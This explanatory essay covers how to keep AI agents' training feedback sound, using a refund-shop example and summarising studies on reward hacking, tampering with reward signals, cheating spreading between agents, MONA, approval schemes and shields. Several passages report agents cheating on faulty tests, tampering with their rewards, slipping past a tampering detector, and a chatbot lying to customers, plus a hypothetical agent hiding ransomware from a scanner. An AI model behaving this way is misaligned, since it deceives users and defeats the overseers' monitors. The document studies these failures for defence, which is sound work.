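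Two measures that act before or during the corrupted training did better. Stopping the model from cheating prevented the wider misbehaviour, and so did telling it during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, although it still learned to cheat. These results support acting early, but safety training on more varied prompts also worked after the damage was done. The standard repair therefore seems to have failed more because it was too narrow than because it was late.

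Intervening before a model learns from corrupted feedback can also fail. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to protect a model by first training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. When the model then learned to cheat on coding problems with faulty tests, it still became misaligned beyond those problems.

Developers might also try to find and remove the bad training data. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) tested this with examples of bad medical advice. These experiments used fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) rather than reinforcement learning, so they apply only indirectly to the refund agent.

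Epifano fine-tuned a model on 6,849 pieces of bad advice mixed with as many ordinary chats. On a standard set of 56 questions, a language-model judge rated 28.5% of the model's coherent answers as misaligned. Training new copies of the model without a random quarter of the bad examples barely lowered the rate, to 26.8%. Replacing those same examples with correct advice lowered it to 19.5%. When Epifano did the same with half of the bad examples, deleting them gave a rate of 26.3% and correcting them gave 14.1%.

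These figures show that a partial clean-up achieves little unless it also supplies right answers. The effect of finding and removing every bad example remains unknown, because even the larger deletion left more than 3,400 in the data. Epifano also found that replacement worked better than deletion, using 605 examples of reward hacking. Deleting a quarter of them left the model's cheating score almost unchanged at 63.5 out of 100, while replacing them with honest solutions lowered it by 21 points. The original model had scored 20.9.

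Epifano also repaired models that had already learned the bad advice. After 107 more training steps on correct medical answers, the share of misaligned answers fell from 28.5% to 2.4%. The same number of steps on ordinary chats reduced it only to 14.9%. Correct answers to medical questions other than the ones that had gone wrong worked about as well, reducing the share to 2.5%. A developer who knows roughly what a model learned wrongly may therefore be able to repair it without finding each bad example.

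The repaired models still gave worse medical advice than the original model, and Epifano didn't test whether the repair survives further training. Epifano also cites work in which later training on harmless data removed misalignment on the same questions, but prompts that resembled the original training could still bring it back. Anthropic's model similarly passed the chat tests but failed as an agent. A few polite conversations would therefore be a poor test of a repaired refund agent, and the shop would have to give it refunds to handle.

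Finding the bad examples also takes work. Epifano's method for tracing the misalignment back to particular examples took about 12 hours on a high-end graphics processor, plus 20 retraining runs to check its ranking. Of the 685 examples it ranked highest, 159 were harmless. A language model that only read the examples cost a few dollars and made a better selection. But a knowledgeable reader can recognize bad medical advice, whereas the shop would have to audit its refunds to know which examples to correct.

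*ARES* (2026) argues that developers should fix the reward model, which scores outputs during training, before they retrain the main model on its scores. Otherwise the flawed scores will reinforce the same behaviour. Fixing the reward model alone isn't enough, because the main model keeps what it has already learned.

### Repairing a group of agents

Agents that share their work can copy each other's errors. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade code that targeted the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. Of the agents working alone, 7% targeted the tests anyway, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted" in a shared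 file.

Vaid then kept the cheat the same and changed the file's description of it. In one experiment, Vaid added a line to the file about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and a penalty the cheat's author had received. The share of agents that cheated fell from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer read every submission and approved only one cheat out of 172. The rejected cheats stayed in the file, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated.

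One explanation Vaid offers is that the file gave the agents a way to pass the faulty test, which every correct program had failed. Agents could see from the label whether the system approved of the cheat, but the label didn't make the code less useful as an example.

This result raises problems for checking both before and after an action runs. A late audit did not undo the cheat's influence. But the reviewer judged the cheats correctly before the system accepted them, much as a checkpoint would, and many agents still cheated. Vaid did not test whether removing rejected cheats from the file would stop the spread. The refund shop could have the same problem if it blocks a bad payment but leaves the request in a log that its other agents read.

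Warnings from honest agents worked well only when the cheat was not labelled "accepted". After an honest agent explained in the team chat that the test was faulty, 20% of agents who had seen an unlabelled cheat still cheated, compared with 82% of those who had seen one labelled "accepted". In a separate experiment with an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning, and two after a second.

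Vaid also tracked how cheating spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but warnings held it at 12%. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

The habit of cheating persisted more within a single conversation than after a handoff to a new agent. On a new problem with an empty file, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The models' weights never changed in these experiments, so a fresh start removed most of the effect. Some models were barely affected even without a fresh start, such as Claude Opus 5.5, which reported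 the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### Going back to an earlier version

A developer who has kept copies of the weights can also return to one saved before the corrupted feedback and train again from there. The bad scores did not affect those weights, so there is nothing to repair. This is the clearest counterexample to the claim that later diagnosis cannot restore what the feedback has damaged.

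Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a plan for advanced AI systems centred on this kind of repair. Developers fine-tune a model and test it for misalignment at several points, using methods that are as independent of each other as possible, such as inspecting the model's internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If a test finds warning signs, they look for the likely cause in the training logs and data. They then rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary, change what seems to have gone wrong, and try again. They keep monitoring the model after release and repeat the process if new warning signs appear.

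The essay's main premise is that developers probably won't understand alignment well enough in time to get it right the first time, but can catch their failures before they do irreparable harm. On this view, post-hoc diagnosis is central because developers use it to decide how far back to go and what to change. Claude 3.7, an earlier Anthropic model, is a limited example. Tests of partly trained versions found signs of reward hacking on coding tasks, and changes to the fine-tuning partly fixed it.

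Anthropic adds that it has seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough pre-release testing clearly could not have caught. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a problem that no test detected would not be counted.

Suppose the refund shop saves the agent's weights at the end of each month, the "resolved" flag breaks at the start of March, and an audit finds the fault in August. To restore an agent that hasn't learned from the bad scores, the shop must still have the weights from the end of February and be able to work out when the fault began. If it goes back only to the end of April, it restores an agent that has already learned from two months of bad scores.

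The shop also has to rescore the tickets using a source that the fault did not affect, because the impossibility theorem still applies to the second attempt. Even then, there may be too few attempts at A to learn from, because the agent was using B for most tickets by August. In that case, the shop would have to collect more.

Going back to February also discards whatever the agent learned correctly in the meantime, unless the shop can repeat that training with sound data. It restores only the weights. If the February agent reads notes the August agent wrote, it starts with the same bad advice, so the shop has to restore or clear the memory too. Neither step corrects the wrong refunds that customers have already received.

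Anthropic acknowledges that each return to an earlier version of a large model may mean throwing away much of an expensive training run. Training a model against its own monitor can also make the monitor less informative, and repeated returns do this to a lesser degree because developers keep whichever model passes the tests. Anthropic thinks developers with excellent versions of all the tests it lists could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without weakening the tests much. With only two or three tests and some bad luck, a handful of repeats could select a misaligned model that passes.

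The plan is meant for systems about as capable as human experts. Anthropic expects it to become less reliable for systems that reason about AI safety much better than people do, since these might get past the tests in ways no human tester had thought of.

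## How does approval before execution keep feedback sound?

The repairs described so far begin after an agent has learned from false scores. Developers can also try to collect scores that the agent's actions can't falsify. The most direct method is to score each action before it runs, because an action that hasn't run can't have changed its own score.

Uesato and colleagues worked out this idea at DeepMind in 2020 to prevent *tampering*, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its feedback. In a design they call human-in-the-loop approval, the agent describes the action it proposes, and a human supervisor scores the proposal before the agent acts.

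Suppose the refund shop's supervisor enters scores on a dashboard, and the agent has a tool that can change the dashboard's settings. An honest refund earns an approval score of 1. Changing the settings earns 0 but adds 5 to the next score the agent reads. If the agent reads its score after acting, it gets 1 for the refund and 0 + 5 = 5 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. If it reads the score before acting, it gets 1 for the refund and 0 for tampering, so it learns to make refunds.

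This approval is a training signal. It becomes a checkpoint only if the program blocks proposals with low scores, which Uesato and colleagues treat as optional. Without blocking, the agent may still change the dashboard now and then, but training won't reward the change.

The supervisor scores each action on its likely later effects as well as its immediate ones. The agent can therefore be *myopic*, meaning that it picks the action with the highest approval at each step and ignores the scores of later steps.

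Scoring actions before they run would not be enough without this restriction. An agent that maximised the sum of two scores could tamper first, scoring 0, and then make a refund that the altered dashboard shows as 6, for a total of 6 instead of the 2 it would get from two honest refunds. A myopic agent considers only the current step, so it chooses the refund, which scores 1, over tampering, which scores 0. If it tampers anyway, every proposal at the next step is scored 5 too high, so the refund still leads by 1.

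### Running one action and scoring another

Waiting for a person to approve every step would make an agent very slow. Uesato and colleagues call human-in-the-loop approval impractical and use it only to explain *decoupled approval*, the method they tested. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its *policy*, the set of probabilities with which it chooses each action. It runs one and asks the supervisor to score the other. Training then uses that score to adjust the probability of the scored action.

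The supervisor can answer after the step is over, when tampering may already have changed the dashboard. The agent can then read four different scores:

| Action the agent runs | Score if it asked about a refund | Score if it asked about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 6 | 5 |

In ordinary training, the agent gets a score only for the action it runs. It gets the 1 in the first row and the 5 in the second, so it learns to prefer tampering. Under decoupled approval, it gets all four scores, and in each row the refund scores 1 higher than tampering.

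If the agent tampers with probability *p*, the average scores are:

- refund: (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 6 = 1 + 5*p*
- tampering: (1 − *p*) × 0 + *p* × 5 = 5*p*

An agent that tampers 20% of the time sees average feedback of 2 for refunds and 1 for tampering. At 90%, the averages are 5.5 and 4.5. The average for refunds is always 1 higher, so training pushes even an agent that tampers most of the time back towards honest refunds.

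Uesato and colleagues prove a general version for policy-gradient training, a family of methods that makes an action more likely in proportion to its score. Let δ(*k*) be the true approval of the action *k* that the agent asked about, *c* the amount that tampering adds, and ∇log π(*k*) the change to the model's weights that makes *k* more likely. The average update is

E[(δ(*k*) + *c*) ∇log π(*k*)] = E[δ(*k*) ∇log π(*k*)] + E[*c*] × E[∇log π(*k*)]

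We can separate the second term because the two draws are independent, which makes *c* unrelated to *k*. Its last factor is zero because the action probabilities must add up to 1, so the pushes cancel on average. This leaves the update that the agent would have received without tampering.

The calculation holds *p* fixed, but *p* changes as the agent learns. As a result, methods that keep a running average of each action's score can rank the actions wrongly. Suppose the agent tampers 90% of the time in the first half of training and 10% in the second half. It asks about tampering mostly in the first half, when the dashboard is usually inflated, and about refunds mostly in the second, when it usually isn't. Averaged over both halves, tampering scores 4.1 and refunds 1.9, although refunds scored 1 point higher in each half.

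Uesato and colleagues found this effect in a small test with two actions, where tampering added 10. They corrected it by giving more weight to scores for actions the agent was unlikely to ask about. With the correction, the learner favoured the honest action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs. Without it, 15 runs reached that level, and none did when the agent asked about the action it had just run. The refund shop would make the same mistake if it took an unweighted average of several months of scores from a changing agent.

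### Tampering that raises only its own score

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score whichever action the supervisor is scoring. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score only for that same action. For example, the refund agent might persuade its supervisor that customers dislike confirming their refunds. The supervisor would then give higher scores for skipping the confirmation and judge everything else as before.

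If the extra 5 goes only to tampering, refunds average 1 and tampering averages 5*p*, so tampering has the higher average when *p* exceeds 0.2. An agent that starts below that level will learn to tamper less, while one that starts above it will learn to tamper more. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupled approval would still work with high probability if self-aggrandizing actions were rare enough at each step, but they leave the proof to later work.

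A limit on the scores also breaks the assumption, but does less harm. If the dashboard can't show more than 5, tampering makes it show 5 for both actions. The refund's lead is then 1 − *p*, which shrinks as tampering becomes more common and disappears only if the agent always tampers. If tampering can change scores in any way, decoupling gives no guarantee, because the impossibility theorem for corrupted rewards applies again.

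### Tests in a world where agents can reach their scores

Most simulations used for reinforcement learning deliver rewards through a channel the agent cannot touch, so it cannot tamper with them. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world without such a channel. The platform stores each score in the positions of two blocks that lie in the same space as the agent. Moving one block falsifies the current score, and moving the other falsifies every later score as well. The researchers measure tampering by comparing the score the program wrote with the score the agent read, but they have no principled way to tell deliberate tampering from an accidental knock.

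In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each. It can also stand on a sensor to unlock a room with a large apple, which is worth 10 points and ends the episode. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the written and read scores ever differed by more than 10. The approval agents learned from scores that did not account for tampering.

| Feedback used in training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
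|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action run, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action run, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent could not reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning keeps a running estimate of each action's value. The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is a rough estimate of how often agents move them by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients had the same rate.

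Replacing ordinary rewards with myopic approval, before any decoupling, reduced tampering the most. The agent trained on ordinary rewards went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. The myopic agents collected apples and tampered when their route happened to take them past a block. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by more than half with Q-learning and by two-thirds with policy gradients.

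How much decoupling adds depends on the task and the approver. In a second task, the approver had learned to avoid tampering, and every approval agent, decoupled or not, tampered in at most 3% of episodes. But in 1,000 small, randomly generated worlds, policy-gradient agents reached at least 80% of the approver's own reward in every world with decoupled approval, and in only 35% of the worlds without decoupling.

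The detector's failure is relevant to monitors. The detector was a neural network that lowered the agent's reward for suspected tampering and ended the episode when it put the probability of tampering above 50%. On a separate agent trained with ordinary rewards, it fired in 98% of episodes. The agent that trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without being stopped in 46% of episodes. Uesato and colleagues think detection can be useful alongside decoupled approval, which at least gives the agent no reward for tampering that the detector misses.

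The approver in these experiments was an unusually good one, a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. A real system would need people to give the approval scores. Training took about 100 million steps, and the results average only two runs per method. The researchers never trained an agent that waited for a score before acting, so the evidence for scoring first is indirect and comes from a method designed to have the same effect.

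Myopia also protects less as single actions become more powerful. Kumar and colleagues point out that when an agent gives instructions to another controller, one choice may set off a long sequence of smaller actions that ends in tampering. A refund agent that can run a script with one tool call could set off such a sequence.

### Planning only as far as the approver can see

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) applied myopic approval to language models in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). The method targets multi-step reward hacks, in which an early action earns no reward itself but sets up an undeserved one later.

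At step *i*, the agent is in state *s*ᵢ and chooses action *a*ᵢ. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action that maximises the current reward plus the expected later ones:

*r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + E[*r*(*s*ᵢ₊₁, *a*ᵢ₊₁) + *r*(*s*ᵢ₊₂, *a*ᵢ₊₂) + …]

MONA maximises

*r*ᴵ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + *r*ᴬ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ)

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the approval, an estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The approval must not use what actually happened after the action. An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans, but it learns a plan only if each step looks useful to the approver or pays off at once.

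Farquhar and colleagues express this as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive on something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. They find these incentives by drawing arrows from the action to everything it affects, and onwards to the rewards that count towards the action's score. The agent has an incentive to control anything on such a path.

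In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects all the states that follow, and their rewards count towards the action's score. The agent therefore has an incentive to control all of those states. Under MONA, later rewards don't count towards the action's score, so the agent has an incentive to control only the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval itself.

An agent that writes its own proposals can gain by making a bad action sound helpful. Scoring the proposal before the action runs does not prevent this.

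Removing the incentive for a behaviour also doesn't guarantee that it never appears. An agent might take a step because it earns approval in its own right, find that the step has made a hack possible, and then carry out the hack. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such steps. They add that a model might pursue a hack for reasons unrelated to its rewards, such as a character it acquired elsewhere in training.

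### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program to pass them. A second copy of the model scored each test for validity and correctness, but not for how well the tests covered the problem. The reward for the program was mainly the share of those tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. The agent could therefore cheat by writing tests that were correct but far too easy.

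The researchers ran each training method with ten random seeds and gave both the same rewards. In ordinary training, the program's reward also reinforced the agent's earlier choice of tests, while under MONA it reinforced only the program.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting numbers, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted its input. The ordinary agent earned more of the reward that both methods used, but the MONA agent's programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

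Farquhar and colleagues told the model to behave like a bad programmer because it could already solve such problems and would otherwise have had little to learn. The experiment shows how the two methods handle the same opportunity to cheat, but it gives little evidence of how often a model given normal instructions would cheat.

Another experiment used a game on a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points for each move. The episode was supposed to end when the camera detected the first box going in. But the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, earning almost 2 points.

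Ordinary training counts that second point when it evaluates the move that blocks the camera. Under MONA, the move brings no immediate reward and gets less approval than a move towards the hole. The approval scores came from a policy that already played the game as intended.

The MONA researchers solved the game with an exact planning method and also trained neural networks on it, with ten runs for each type of training. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the data they released. The ordinary agents hacked in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agents never hacked and did the task as intended in 99.9%. Heath's figures confirm the published result, but they do not come from an independent set of full training runs.

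In this small game, at least, MONA's sound feedback could also remove the hack after an agent had learned it. When the researchers started from a policy that always blocked the camera, training led it to the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a new agent needed. They tried this three times, with similar results.

### Approval that depends on the outcome

An approver who tries to be more accurate by looking at what an action leads to before scoring it can undo the benefit of MONA. In the experiment on loan applications, MONA stopped the agent from passing a forbidden fact in disguise to its own later decision, but the hack returned when the researchers calculated approval by letting a frozen model finish the task and scoring its decision. The agent could still gain by steering the frozen model, even though it no longer gained from cooperating with its own later steps.

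Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

1. The approver works out how they would finish the task themselves, and approves actions that would help them do it.
2. The approver predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next.
3. The approver asks a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market.
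4. The approver finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and scores the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the approver scores the result.
6. The agent finishes the real task, and the approver passes on the final reward.

The last option is just ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second option to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. A person who can't write a good plan may still be able to recognise one.

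The list shows that approving an action before it runs isn't enough to keep feedback sound. The fifth option lets the approver score an action before it runs in the real world, but if the simulator is perfect, the agent has much the same incentives as in ordinary training. For example, if the refund shop tests a proposed policy on simulated customers and bases its approval on their reviews, it can still approve refunds that customers aren't owed.

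Approval can also keep feedback sound when it comes after the action has run. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an approver could commission a research project or open a prediction market to help judge an action, even if the answer comes too late to use while the agent is running. The approver must judge the action on what someone could have foreseen, without looking at the result. The judgement must also be independent of the action, which by then may have altered the records or the approver's opinion.

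### What approval misses

MONA cannot prevent a hack that fits into one step. In the test-writing experiment, the agent could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer instead of solving the problem.

Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit, but reply that single-step hacks are often easier to detect than hacks spread over many steps, and that designers should make each step small enough for the approver to judge accurately. This advice is practical but not guaranteed to work, and they don't know how small the steps would have to be for an agent far more capable than people. For the refund agent, it might mean approving each payment and each settings change separately, instead of approving a single script that makes them all at once.

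Another objection is that the method also discards good plans whose value nobody foresees. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, top players first took one of the program's moves for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An approver who shared their first impression would have rated it poorly. Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA would probably never learn such a move. In Go, though, the rules define winning exactly, so a strategy that wins is good even if nobody understands it. When the reward is imperfect, a strategy that nobody understands may have scored well only because the reward was wrong.

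MONA can provably do better than copying an expert. Suppose the approval for an action equals the reward an expert could expect to collect if they took over right after it. An agent that always chooses the action with the highest immediate reward plus approval will then do at least as well as the expert from every starting point. It does better whenever it finds an action that the expert would not have chosen but that leaves the expert in a better position. The proof concerns the reward as measured, so it does not show that the extra reward reflects better behavior.

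In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to improve their monitoring rather than use MONA on the systems of the time, because people could probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it caused a catastrophe. They were concerned about developers training a more capable agent against its monitor. In their example, an agent trying to make money starts sending ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. Ordinary training may then teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code gains no extra approval, even if the approver has never thought of that trick. The REALab agent that slipped past its detector is a small example of the problem they describe.

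All of these methods need an approver who understands what the agent proposes. Decoupled approval makes this harder, because the approver often has to imagine the results of an action the agent never takes. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the agent might help the approver, or that two systems could debate the proposal. Farquhar and colleagues suggest letting the agent explain why its action is a good idea, but warn that this makes single-step hacks more likely, since the explanation may mislead the approver. Using a stronger predictor creates a different problem, because its output may predict a high reward without showing that the agent will get it by cheating.

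The approver does not have to be perfect. In the camera game, Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval scores. The agent then had to plan more steps ahead to do the task reliably, and planning further ahead generally makes hacking more likely. But even with large errors, they found a planning distance at which the agent performed well and did not hack. Random errors are a milder test than the biased errors of a misled supervisor.

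Heath tried a more realistic approver in the same game. It combined two simple classifiers trained on sampled moves. One estimated the chance that a move would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the chance that it would lead to the hack. The approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes.

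That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the hack back. Heath also notes that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. The second classifier had learned what the hack looked like, which gave this approver help that MONA is meant to work without.

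## What can feedback lose when judgement comes before the outcome?

A checkpoint meant to preserve the link between an agent's choice and its outcome can also break it. Anyone who approves an action in advance has to predict its result, and the agent may influence that prediction. If the checkpoint blocks the action, nobody finds out how it would have turned out. If the checkpoint substitutes a safer action, training may credit the good result to the unsafe action the agent chose.

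### Predictions the agent can influence

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, with rewards based on people's ratings of the model's answers. People usually give these ratings straight after the conversation, before they have acted on the advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that such a rating depends on what the user expects to happen, and the chatbot has just shaped those expectations.

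They distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation. Let *z* be the customer's state of mind afterwards, *s* the state of the world, and *U*(*s*, *z*) the customer's expected benefit from acting in that world with that state of mind.

- The *foresight value* is the average of *U*(*s*, *z*) when *s* comes from the customer's own beliefs, which depend on *z*.
- The *hindsight value* is the average of *U*(*s*, *z*) when *s* comes from a world model, a model that predicts outcomes and that developers can run without showing it the conversation.

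The customer's state of mind affects both values, because the customer decides what to buy after hearing the advice. It also affects the foresight value by changing how good the purchase looks. A chatbot that falsely says a television has 8K resolution therefore raises the foresight value. The lie may change which television the customer buys, but not that television's resolution, so it doesn't raise the hindsight value.

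Liang and colleagues tested this in simulated shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. The chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three options, and the customer had to ask it about the features. True utility was −1 if the customer chose an option that lacked a required feature, and 0 if they chose nothing. Otherwise it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, paying $1,860 for a suitable television when another cost $1,438 would give a utility of 0.77.

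In one conversation, the customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Two televisions had 8K resolution, at $1,860 and $1,438, and a third, at $1,010, had no stated resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that the $1,010 television had 8K resolution, and the customer chose it. The chatbot trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome recommended the $1,438 one.

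The table shows the shopping results for one small model, Llama-2-7B, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1. PPO trains on answers the model produces during training, while DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons.

| Training method | When the customer rated the chatbot | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
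| DPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. The same happened with restaurants and courses. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and simulated the outcomes. When the chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes instead, PPO still reached a true utility of 0.12. That model's simulations were less accurate, but their errors did not depend on what the chatbot had told the customer, so training did not reward the chatbot for distorting them.

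The researchers then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people. Each person received a shopping requirement, questioned a chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
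| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings showed almost no sign that one chatbot was much worse than the other. Someone who approved advice based on those ratings would have misjudged it, because they would have judged it before the outcome, as a checkpoint does.

This seems to conflict with the case for approval in advance, since the hacks that MONA had stopped returned when the approver looked at outcomes. The two findings are consistent if what matters is whether the agent can influence the judgement. A shopping chatbot can easily change what a customer expects of a television, but not the television itself. By contrast, an agent that can edit the records of its own results can influence any judgement based on them, so an approver who ignores those records may judge it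 better.

A supervisor who reads only the refund agent's summary ("the customer has confirmed and is owed $54.04") is predicting the outcome from information the agent controls. Checking the order and the customer's own message before the refund runs avoids this problem, as does checking the payment ledger afterwards, provided the agent can't write to the ledger.

Hindsight can also stop too soon. Liang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator sees only *N* steps of the outcome, the estimated difference in utility between two chatbots can be wrong by at most

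γᴺ⁺¹(*r*max − *r*min)/(1 − γ)

where γ is the weight that each step has relative to the one before, and *r*max and *r*min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a step. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. A customer who has just learned that a television has 8K resolution still doesn't know whether it will break next year.

### Refused actions have no outcome

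Suppose the refund agent proposes 100 refunds. The checkpoint allows 70, and 63 of those turn out to be right. The shop knows that 90% of the allowed refunds were right, but it doesn't know how many of the 30 blocked refunds would have been. This is called *one-sided feedback* because the shop sees outcomes only for the refunds that the checkpoint allows.

If all 30 refused refunds were wrong, the checkpoint stopped 30 of the 37 bad ones. If 27 of the 30 were right, the refused refunds were right as often as the allowed ones, and refusing 30 at random would have worked equally well. The log is the same in both cases, so the shop can tell only that between 63 and 93 of the agent's 100 proposals were right. More proposals of the same kind won't narrow that range.

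The missing outcomes also make the checkpoint's mistakes hard to correct. If the checkpoint wrongly refuses every refund to a gift card, the agent never produces a successful gift-card refund that would reveal the mistake. Reinforcement learning researchers call a checkpoint that blocks unsafe actions a *shield*. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) warns that an inaccurate shield can discard the best safe actions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a shield that updates itself from new data, and finds that it has to explore some actions it does not currently allow, which reduces safety somewhat.

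A developer can at least tell the agent when the checkpoint, or shield, refuses an action. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared agents that learned only from the actions they executed with agents that also received a reward of −100 for each blocked action. The penalty improved learning. Once the shield was removed, agents that had trained behind it without the penalty performed worse and broke more safety rules than agents that had never had a shield.

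But the −100 is based on the checkpoint's judgement, not the action's result. An agent trained on it will learn to avoid gift-card refunds even if the checkpoint is wrong about them. To find out whether the checkpoint is wrong, the shop needs outcomes for some of the refused refunds.

One way to get them is to run all 30 refused refunds in a sandbox, a test copy of the shop's systems where a refund moves no real money, and compare the results with what each customer was due. This works for errors that the copy reproduces, such as a wrong amount or a wrong card. It won't show how a real customer would have reacted, or whether the bank would have rejected the payment.

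Another way is to let a small random share of the refused actions run. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong give a theoretical reason for this. If an operator always overrides a learning agent in some situation, the agent may never learn the best policy. They propose overriding it with a probability that stays below 1 but rises towards 1 over time. Under one of their schedules, the operator still skips up to 1 in 100 overrides after the agent has been in the same situation 10,000 times.

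A 1 in 100 chance of a mistaken $12 refund is tolerable, but the same chance of wrongly deleting a customer's account isn't, so the shop should release a refused action only if a mistake would be cheap and easy to undo. Suppose the checkpoint refuses 300 of 1,000 proposals, and 200 of those are refunds of less than $20. If the program releases each of the 200 with a probability of 10%, about 20 refunds will go through. If 12 of the 20 prove right, the shop can estimate that about 60% of its small refusals, or 120 in all, were mistakes. The standard error is 11 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 39% to 81%.

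The eight wrong refunds would cost the shop less than $160, and the shop would learn that its checkpoint is probably too strict with small refunds. It would learn nothing about the 100 larger ones, which may fail for different reasons. As with the ticket audit, the draw has to be random, because refusals that staff picked as harmless would make the checkpoint look stricter than it is.

### Replaced actions can mislead training

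Suppose the agent has to clear out duplicate customer records. It proposes "delete", and the checkpoint runs "archive" instead. The duplicates disappear from view, nothing is lost, and the task scores 1. If the trainer attaches that score to the agent's proposal, training makes "delete" more likely, although deleting the records might have destroyed an order history and scored −1.

In the log, proposing "delete" and proposing "archive" both score 1, so the agent can't learn which is better. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). They study filters that correct machines such as robots by replacing an unsafe movement with the nearest safe one. Several unsafe movements can be replaced with the same safe one, and they then all earn the same reward, however far each was from being safe.

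*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) warns that an agent's *critic*, the part that estimates how good an action is, can overvalue unsafe proposals because the safety filter prevented their consequences. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) notes that when a filter switches to a fixed fallback, the executed action no longer depends on the agent's policy. The agent then learns little about how to avoid the next intervention.

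The designers of shields faced this problem early. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from formal safety rules and a simplified model of the agent's surroundings. The shield blocks any action that would leave it unable to guarantee that the agent keeps the rules. In one example, an agent controls the valve that lets water into a 100-litre tank. Once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds and lets in up to 2 litres per second. The shield won't let the agent open it when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the tank could then overflow before the valve closes.

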